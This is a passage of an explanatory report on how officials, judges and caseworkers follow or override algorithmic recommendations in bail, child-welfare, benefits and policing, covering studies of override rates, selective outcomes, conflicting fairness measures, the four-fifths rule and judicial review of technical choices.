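Albright cites a study of immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study could not show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation.

The Kentucky judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases that carried a lenient recommendation, since adding 15 points to 31 per cent gives about 46 per cent. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent, when it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The effect on release was probably smaller than the effect on bail partly because some defendants who were spared money bail would have paid it anyway.

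### Who benefited from the recommendation

Defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but they did not benefit equally. Albright (2024) compared Black and white defendants in the March 2024 version of her paper but left this analysis out of the April 2025 version.

Before the law took effect, judges gave lenient bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants at similar rates, 31.2 per cent for white defendants and 29.8 per cent for Black defendants. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. A gap also opened between white and Black defendants with identical scores.

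Most of the racial gap arose because judges in different counties responded differently to the law, not because individual judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of defendants were Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, while the share was above 30 per cent in a handful. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

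Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges less political cover in racially mixed places. This would fit the blame explanation, but she did not measure political cover directly. Her data also could not fully separate a county's racial make-up from whether it was rural, and the relationship lost statistical significance once she accounted for rurality.

### Judges facing re-election

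If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, they should do so more when they face re-election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges in competitive partisan elections. It covers 38,953 hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, and judges released 67 per cent of those defendants.

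Just before the vote, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. The rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested hardly changed, so the extra detention did little for public safety.

Saved effort and automation bias don't explain this well, since there is no obvious reason for either to rise before an election and fall after it. Fear of blame explains the timing well, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain gives an opponent an easy line of attack. But a nervous judge might detain more high-risk defendants before an election even if the court had no algorithm. The study is therefore better evidence that judges respond to scrutiny than that they use the recommendation as cover. It also rests on only 17 judges who faced the voters.

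Fear of blame led to more lenient decisions in Kentucky but harsher ones here. The direction depends on what the software recommends, so whoever sets the threshold also decides which choice will feel safe to the official or judge.

### When the recommendation is a finished draft

A language model can give an official a complete decision letter, with findings and reasons, instead of a score or a suggested action. Niu argues that such a draft becomes a default because rejecting it means starting again.

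Her main comparison is with Ming China. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep power in his own hands, but no one person could read all the documents arriving from the provinces. Secretaries began attaching a slip to each document with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer, which meant working through the problem himself. In practice he usually approved the slip, and much of the power to govern passed to the people who wrote them.

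Suppose Reyes needs two minutes to approve a draft suspension letter, twenty to check it against the file and forty to write a different one. He can override a preselected button in a few clicks, but he needs twenty minutes just to find out whether he disagrees with a draft. Checking every draft would use up most of the time the software was meant to save. Fluent writing makes skipping the check more tempting, because an invented fact can read as smoothly as a true one.

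Niu probably overstates how stark the choice is, since Reyes could correct one paragraph rather than accept or reject the whole draft. But people who edit a draft tend to keep the facts it includes and not add others. If the draft leaves out Varga's shift rota, Reyes is unlikely to add it while fixing a sentence about her payslips.

Drafts may also offer less protection from blame than officials expect. Niu argues that someone who overrides a system and gets it wrong bears full responsibility, while someone who follows it can point to its reliability. But in her own example, the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca*, the court punished a lawyer who filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The Kentucky judges could defend their decisions by citing a law that recommended them, but an official who signs a bad draft may have no similar defense.

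Niu bases her argument on history and on research into older kinds of automation. Her paper includes a statistical study of many countries between 2016 and 2024, but it examines how often AI failures become public, and she did not measure how often officials accept drafts. The Anthropic study is closer to the question, since most analysts in it adopted the outcome measure their AI agent favoured, but those analysts were choosing how to analyse data, not ruling on anyone's claim.

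A benefit office could test whether caseworkers follow a draft decision partly because they see it before making their own. Using old, closed files, it could show some caseworkers the draft straight away and ask others to record their own decision before opening it. A few of the drafts would be deliberately wrong. If the first group approved more of these, seeing the draft early would be part of the cause. The office could also tell half of each group that a colleague had written the drafts, which would show whether automation bias was involved as well.

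## Do people improve decisions when they depart from the default?

An official can make a mistake by following a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one, so overrides improve decisions only if they correct more errors than they create. Tom Reyes would have corrected an error if he had overridden the suspension of Ines Varga's payment, because her claim was sound. But by overriding the next claimant's suspension too, he might have paid someone who was hiding a second job.

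### How often do officials override?

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The estimate informs decisions about parole and temporary leave. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the tool's risk level is right. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official estimated that the validators agree with the tool in at least 95 per cent of cases.

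Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner again after she reports him. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score 95 per cent of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit had limited data. But The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that officials were still giving the figure.

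The lowest override rate comes from Poland, where job centres introduced software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that could apply for different kinds of help. Clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 of its results, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The Polish clerks probably did not agree with the other 99 results. Most lacked the time to consider a result in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software also recorded every change and prompted clerks to type a justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

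Elsewhere, a low override rate may have a more innocent explanation, because staff can influence a result before it appears. RisCanvi's score already reflects the judgement of the professionals who enter the risk factors. When a person described their main obstacle to finding work, Polish clerks had to match the answer to one of 22 listed options. A clerk could change the result by picking a different option, without recording an override, and some offices adjusted results to suit the claimant.

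Acceptance rates also depend on which overrides the rules allow. AlgorithmWatch and The Markup both describe Spanish officers raising a score by hand. If officers cannot also lower one, every score they consider too high counts as accepted.

Or the tool may be right often enough that a careful person would usually agree with it. *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, ICREA's summary of that researcher's work, describes RisCanvi as about as accurate as human experts. But the person and the tool can agree and both be wrong. AlgorithmWatch reports a calculation from 2014 data that found more than four in five of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. The Catalan authorities have since revised the tool.

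An override rate also doesn't show which recommendations officials choose to override. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each office overrides 40.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office A** | 35 | 5 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| **Office B** | 2 | 38 | 48 + 38 = 86 |

Office A and Office B both override the default in 4 per cent of cases. Office A's overrides cut the number of wrong results from 50 to 20, while Office B picks the cases to override at random and raises the number to 86.

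Real agencies are hard to place in this table. About 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk reported further harm, as did 14 per cent of those rated at low risk. Judicial reviewers examined 98 killings and found that 55 of the women had one of those two ratings. Ideally, officers would have overridden those scores. But the review covered only killings, so it cannot show how many women with low scores stayed safe, or whether officers had any evidence at the time that would have distinguished them from the women who were killed.

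### Outcomes that nobody sees

To count good and bad overrides, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the override. In bail cases, that information is missing for everyone a judge detains, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a burglary. This is the *selective-outcome problem*, in which records contain outcomes only for the people officials chose to release. Outcomes for released defendants may not show how detained defendants with the same risk score would have behaved, because the judge may have detained someone for a reason the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

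*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent of recommendations.

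A lenient judge will usually see more released defendants get into trouble than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Their measure was

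Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. If Δ is positive, the judge predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm.

Court records provided *M*(judge), but *M*(algorithm) had to be estimated because judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. The court's rota made this easier by assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone with a score below some cutoff, her records would show how that whole group behaves, including the kind of people stricter judges detain.

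The method works even if no judge released every defendant below a given risk cutoff. For defendants below the cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, then repeated this for other cutoffs.

For example, the algorithm recommended release for 84.5 per cent of defendants, and the line for this group reached a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16 per cent would have a Δ of 2.2 percentage points. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on how they assumed detained defendants would have behaved.

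### Why most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be below half.

A judge does worse than chance if the people she detains are safer, on average, than the people she releases. The judges in the study released 83 per cent of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent. The estimated rate if they had released everyone was 14.7 per cent. If both figures are right, about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. That number is rough, because it depends on where the extended line ends, but it suggests that the judges were often detaining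 the wrong people.

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to pick out the successful 10 per cent, so the researchers split the judges into a weaker group, who were at least 90 per cent likely to have done worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender and political affiliation made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

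The groups differed in their use of *private information*, meaning anything the judge knows that the algorithm does not use. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. Each model applies the judges' usual habits without their exceptions. The stronger judges did better than their model, so their exceptions helped, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by sticking to their habits.

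Some of these exceptions show up in the data. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as posing a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After seeing a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less on race.

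These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and involved no questions to the defendant. The study therefore measures quick overrides based mostly on the rest of that report. Judges who had heard an hour of evidence might do better.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, or "screen in". Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted chance that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool displays "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval.

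For a time, a software fault made some of the tool's database queries return zero when the true answer was something else, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

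Workers screened in 66 per cent of the cases that showed the mandatory label, but only 57 per cent of those that showed it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent when the score was an underestimate and about 30 per cent otherwise. Outside the top band, an overestimated score made little difference to how often they screened cases in.

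The investigations that followed support the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases in the same 11 to 15 band, the county provided services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others. These figures also have a selective-outcome problem, since nobody visited the families whom workers screened out.

Workers had heard the phone call and could still find the correct facts in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. A worker could therefore reject a wrong score because the family's history looked worse than the score implied, without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would also reject wrong scores.

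The workers succeeded only partly, since they still screened in more than half of the cases falsely labeled mandatory. The study also counts a score as wrong only when it differs from the tool's own corrected score. It shows that workers can catch bad data, but it doesn't test whether they would notice that the tool was predicting the wrong thing.

### The racial gap in screening

Another study of the same hotline compared the decisions workers made with the tool from 2016 to 2018 with a simulation of the same period in which the county investigated every child whom the tool rated high risk. It reported that workers had reduced the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates from 20 percentage points in the simulation to 9 in practice.

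After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new screen-in rates also allow a comparison with the period before the tool.

| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
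| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap in the workers' decisions barely changed when the county introduced the tool. Their overrides prevented the much larger gap that automatically following the tool would have produced.

The smaller gap does not prove that workers chose the right cases to override, because random departures also shrink a gap. If workers had followed the tool for 40 per cent of children and flipped a coin for the rest, the gap would have been 0.4 × 17.9, or about 7 points.

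Accuracy might distinguish skill from chance, but the result changed when the data were corrected. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the workers were right for 50.4 per cent and the tool alone for 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues decline to say which is more accurate. They also object to the comparison because it scores workers on the tool's targets, which are not what workers are trying to predict.

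In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the tool instead reduced a racial disparity in workers' decisions. Without the tool, workers screened in Black children with below-median risk scores far more often than other children at similar risk, but with it the rates were comparable. Harm also fell more among screened-out Black children than among screened-out white children when workers had the tool. Workers and tools can evidently each reduce the other's biases, so a narrower racial gap in one county is weak evidence about the effect of overrides in another.

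### Two scores for the same applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) used such disagreements to test how much a score influences experts. The researchers worked with a selective American university that gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. They trained one model on one year of past applications and another on two years. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

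The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and those scores were about two points apart on average. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data rule out effects much larger than 1 percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 per cent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an effect of 1 percentage point would still raise such an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

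Lee and colleagues could not tell why the effect was so small. Officers may have mostly ignored the scores, or they may have used them without caring much about the difference between a 6 and an 8.

The result is weak evidence about agencies that act on a score automatically. At the university, a person reviewed every application, there was no threshold, and the score did not come with a recommendation. In Varga's case, one model might give a score of 34 and an equally accurate one 28. With a threshold of 30, the second score would not affect her payment, and Reyes would never see her file. The findings are more relevant to public offices where experienced staff read every file and treat the score as one fact among many.

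The experiment also does not show whether the officers made good decisions. The models predicted the university's past choices, and there is no agreed standard for a correct admissions decision.

### Why the studies reach different results

An override can improve a decision only if the official knows a relevant fact that the system has missed. The hotline workers often knew such facts, whereas the bail judges had mostly a page of further details, some of them useless for prediction. People without such information may override the wrong recommendations. Lee and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova (2024), who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. An agency therefore can't assume that officials will notice large errors. Overriding more often isn't necessarily better. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring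 in which the managers who overrode most often ended up with worse employees.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a paper on RisCanvi, cites research in which assessments were most accurate when they followed a set structure and trained professionals could overrule the model. But more experienced bail judges did no better than newer ones. This may be because people learn from experience mainly when they find out whether they were right, and a bail judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved.

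Workload probably matters as well, but none of these studies varied it, so they can't show how much difference more time would make.

Researchers also score overrides in different ways. The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial tool, covered 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges made both kinds of error about as often with the assessment as without it. Good and bad overrides may have cancelled out, or the assessment may have changed few decisions. Another analysis of the trial compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions judges made without it. The tool did worse because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended.

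This result can be consistent with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two comparisons measure different things. The trial's researchers tested the tool at its own threshold, which was too strict, so judges could do better than the tool just by being less harsh. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so judges could do better only by ranking defendants more accurately. The same judge could therefore do better than the algorithm in the first comparison and worse in the second.

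### Judging an override by the measure it rejects

Suppose Reyes overrides 20 suspensions because the families are about to lose their homes, and investigators later record overpayments on 8 of these claims. If he had instead picked the 20 flagged claims with the lowest scores, the number might have been 6. He chose badly by the agency's measure, which counts overpayments but not evictions. However, his choices may have better served the statute's aim of helping people who cannot meet essential living costs.

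Many studies of overrides use the default metric to judge departures from the default. When an official departs from the default to pursue a lawful aim that the metric leaves out, the decision will look wrong even if it is right.

The objection is weaker for Angelova and colleagues' study of bail, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also tested whether the weaker judges might have had other goals. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who predicted better also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Even so, rearrest is only a proxy for offending, and an algorithm built to predict rearrest has an advantage when tested partly on rearrest.

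Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study in which Rambachan reanalysed an earlier set of bail decisions with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This minimum is compatible with the 90 per cent from the mid-Atlantic city, but it is a much more modest claim because it depends on weaker assumptions.

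Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia's courts use a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for some offenders, and judges there often gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to commit another, so a sentence that looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent reoffending may not be one.

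Stevenson and Doleac, who studied the Virginia tool, estimated that always following its recommendations would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. They had to assume that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the selective-outcome problem affects this estimate too. Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether the judges' departures improved decisions, because that depends on how much extra crime is worth accepting to keep someone out of prison.

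Officials can't use this objection to excuse every bad override. They should be able to name a lawful aim and produce some evidence that their overrides served it. In Reyes's case, the agency could check whether the 20 families kept their homes more often than similar families whose payments it suspended. The Virginia judges could defend their leniency towards young defendants as a view about blame, but not the longer sentences they tended to give Black defendants when they departed from the tool's advice.

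## How far does the law fix the measure?

Tom Reyes could defend his overrides only because the statute set a broad aim, helping people who "cannot meet essential living costs", and let the agency decide how to measure it. Some laws give officials much less freedom, and others give more.

### Formulas, aims and standards

The strictest laws specify the calculation. The US Food and Nutrition Act sets a household's monthly food benefit at the cost of a "thrifty food plan" minus 30 per cent of the household's net income, and it lists the deductions from gross income. If the plan costs $300 for someone who lives alone on a net income of $400, the benefit is $300 − 0.3 × $400 = $180. A caseworker who thinks the recipient needs $220 cannot pay that amount. Australia goes further in aged care, where software works out the result and no official can change it.

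A formula still leaves choices open, because someone has to supply the inputs. The Department of Agriculture decides what goes into the thrifty food plan, and its 2021 revision raised the plan's cost by 21 per cent while the formula stayed the same. States can choose whether to count the income a household expects this month or the income it received in an earlier month. That choice could matter a great deal to someone with irregular shifts, like Ines Varga.

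Other laws state an aim and leave the method to the authority. Section 149 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It lists protected characteristics, such as age, disability, race and sex, but does not specify how to measure discrimination. A police force could compare how many men and women it stops because of its software, or how many of each it stops by mistake, and the two comparisons might lead to opposite conclusions.

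The loosest laws set only a standard. Under US federal bail law, a judge must release a defendant on a simple promise to return unless that would not "reasonably assure" the defendant's appearance or would "endanger the safety" of others. The statute doesn't specify a probability, a time period or which harms count, so anyone who builds a risk tool for this decision has to define "endanger" as a variable in a dataset.

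That step can change the meaning a lot. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that COMPAS's guide for practitioners defines recidivism as any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, so a shoplifting charge counts the same as an assault. Designers have a practical reason to define it broadly, since arrests for violence are relatively rare and a model needs many examples to learn from. But someone likely to be caught with drugs may be very unlikely to hurt anyone.

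A precise law can still set a bad measure, but its precision makes it easier to show that an agency used the wrong one. Robodebt's income averaging could be challenged because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. If the legislation had required only a reasonable estimate of income, the government would have had a stronger defence in Deanna Amato's case.

### How courts review the choice that remains

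Where the law leaves a choice, courts can still check how an authority made it. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* examines how English judicial review might apply to technical choices. In these cases, a judge who would have chosen differently can intervene only if the authority broke a legal rule.

She starts from the premise that the question "how good is this system?" has several correct answers. She imagines software that looks for suns among 23 shapes, 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It picks out 7 shapes, 4 of which are suns.

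| Metric | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How many of the suns did it find? | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Specificity | How many of the bolts did it reject? | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Precision | How many of its picks were suns? | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Accuracy | How many shapes did it classify correctly? | 10 of 23 (43%) |

The most important metric depends on which mistake is worse. For a cancer test, it may be sensitivity, because a missed tumour can kill. A benefit office worried about suspending correct claims would care more about specificity and precision. English law has no general rule on which metric an authority must use, but four existing rules limit its choice.

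An authority must consider everything the law makes relevant and ignore what is irrelevant. This may be Varga's best argument, since her statute is about living costs and the income test leaves out rent. The rule is harder to apply to a learned model, which uses whatever correlates with the outcome. Williams mentions market research that found HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. If a decision depended on how a person voted, a model could predict their vote partly from their shopping. The prediction might be accurate, but a human official who relied on a person's choice of sauce would probably lose in court, because people expect a relevant factor to have some causal connection to the outcome.

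Courts usually let the authority decide how much weight to give a relevant factor. A claimant would therefore struggle to win by arguing that the authority gave too little weight to false positives. Williams suggests that judges should defer less when a system has a particularly bad effect on one group of people, even if equality law does not protect that group.

An authority must also not *fetter* its discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that it refuses to listen to anyone with a reason for an exception. A default metric is therefore safest as a starting point. English courts accepted the scoring systems that councils use to allocate disability support partly because the scores were "only a starting point". Similarly, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but required them to give other factors that independently supported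 the sentence.

Williams uses an example from medicine to counter a claim suppliers might make, that their predictions are already individual because each person gets a separate score. The cancer drug vemurafenib works only on tumours with a certain mutation, so doctors test each patient for the mutation before prescribing it. No such test can show whether Varga is among the 34 per cent of similar claimants whom an investigator would find overpaid. The score describes people like her, so an official still has to look at her own case.

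A third rule requires a decision to be rational. English judges have struck down one measure because it was "not rationally capable" of achieving its aim and another because it did more harm than good. Williams would use this rule against feedback loops, such as when a risk score leads to a prison sentence that makes the person more likely to reoffend. Most default metrics, though, can meet this standard easily. Last month's gross pay has some connection to need, so a court would probably find the income test rational even if income after rent would be a much better measure.

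The last rule, on reasons, often gives people a right to know the substance of the case against them so that they can answer it. Williams gives an American example. Houston's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of the scores. The district then settled and stopped using the scores. But a right to check the calculation does not settle whether the score was a good measure of teaching. Likewise, an agency could explain every step of Varga's score without explaining why it chose overpayments as the target.

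### What the police did not count

In *Bridges* (2020), a court applied a law that names only an aim. South Wales Police used facial recognition at public events to find people on a watchlist. Over about a year, the software produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct. A police officer reviewed the alerts and saw no bias by sex or ethnicity. White northern Europeans made up about 98 per cent of both the correct and the false alerts.

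The officer could see only the people who had triggered an alert, because the force immediately deleted the data on everyone else to protect their privacy. He could work out precision from the alerts alone, and it was 34 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women. He noted that some of the false alerts for women mainly matched two people with unusually generic faces. But he could not work out what share of innocent men and women the software flagged, because he did not know how many of each had walked past the camera.

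The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached section 149 by failing to check the software for bias or have someone independent do so. The supplier's wish to keep its training data confidential did not excuse this failure. The force also argued that two people, including a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and that a human check on each match did not show whether the software was biased.

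Section 149 therefore made the police responsible for measuring bias, but the court did not choose the measure or say how much bias would be too much. Williams expects that judges will have to deal with such questions in later cases and will need to understand the statistics in some detail.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Choosing one measure of fairness can rule out another. Suppose Varga's agency compares two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In Group A, 400 claims are wrong, a *base rate* of 40 per cent, and in Group B the base rate is 20 per cent. In each group, the agency's model catches 75 per cent of the wrong claims, and 75 per cent of the claims it flags are wrong.

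| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 400 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 600 | 800 |
| Claims flagged | 400 | 200 |
| True positives | 300 | 150 |
| False positives | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 600 = 16.7% | 50 ÷ 800 = 6.25% |
| Claims not flagged | 600 | 800 |

The agency could rightly say that it treats the groups equally, because sensitivity and precision are the same for both. A claimant in Group A could also rightly answer that people with correct claims are almost three times as likely to be flagged in her group as in Group B.

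The gap follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the model's sensitivity and *v* its precision. Among *n* people, the model catches *tpn* wrong claims. These make up a share *v* of everyone it flags, so it flags *tpn* ÷ *v* people, and *tpn* × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* of them are false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* correct claims gives the false-positive rate:

*f* = *t* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*.

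For Group A this is 0.75 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75), or 16.7 per cent. For Group B, replacing 0.4 ÷ 0.6 with 0.2 ÷ 0.8 gives 6.25 per cent.

If *t* and *v* are equal across groups, the only part of the formula that can differ is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which grows with the base rate. The group with the larger share of wrong claims must then have the higher false-positive rate, unless the model never flags a correct claim or flags nobody. The share of people flagged, *tp* ÷ *v*, must also differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship between the error rates in 2017.

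The agency could equalise false-positive rates instead, but it would have to give up something else. To bring Group A's rate down to 6.25 per cent and still catch 300 wrong claims, it could flag only about 38 correct ones. Precision in Group A would rise to 89 per cent, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a claimant in Group A than in Group B. Few agencies have a model that could do this. More likely, the agency would raise the threshold for Group A and miss more of its wrong claims.

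The dispute over COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, follows the same pattern. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labeled higher risk. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' recorded rearrest rates differ.

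Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that the recorded rates are doubtful, because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. They cite evidence that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often as white people. In their view, COMPAS measures the chance of rearrest without bias, and the bias comes from using rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

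In the benefit example, suppose Group B really had 400 wrong claims, like Group A, but investigators recorded only half of them. The model flagged 200 people in Group B, so it caught at most half of the group's wrong claims, even though its measured sensitivity was 75 per cent in both groups.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that making a model fairer need not make it worse at predicting actual crime, even if it gets worse at predicting arrests. That is plausible to the extent that biased policing explains the difference in arrest rates. But they also lack a record of who offends, so they cannot show that the true rates are equal. The formula also applies to the true rates, whatever they are.

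### The four-fifths rule

In the benefit example, the model leaves 600 people alone in Group A and 800 in Group B, a ratio of 0.75. Under a well-known American rule, a ratio below four-fifths would be a warning sign. The rule covers jobs rather than benefits, but designers of fairness tests for software have borrowed it.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The EEOC applies the guidelines when it enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main statute on job discrimination (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Under the guidelines, agencies will "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the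 guidelines calls this a rule of thumb and says that the agencies did not intend it as a legal definition.

The rule helped officials decide which employers to look at. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must show that the test is valid, for example that people who score well on it do the job better. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 would usually not have to show this, even if its test were invalid.

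Treating four-fifths as a legal pass mark gives strange results when numbers are small or very large. If a firm hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If a firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, although the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines allow for both situations by taking into account whether a difference is statistically and practically significant. Software that checks only whether a ratio is above 0.8 does not test for this significance.

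The result also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Suppose a fraud model flags 4 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another for investigation. People in the first group are twice as likely to face an investigation, but if the analyst counts the people who are not flagged, the shares are 96 and 98 per cent, which are close enough to pass easily.

An agency can even meet the rule without helping anyone. In the benefit example, it could flag another 50 people in Group B, perhaps at random. The ratio would then be 600 ÷ 750, which is exactly 0.8.

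### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

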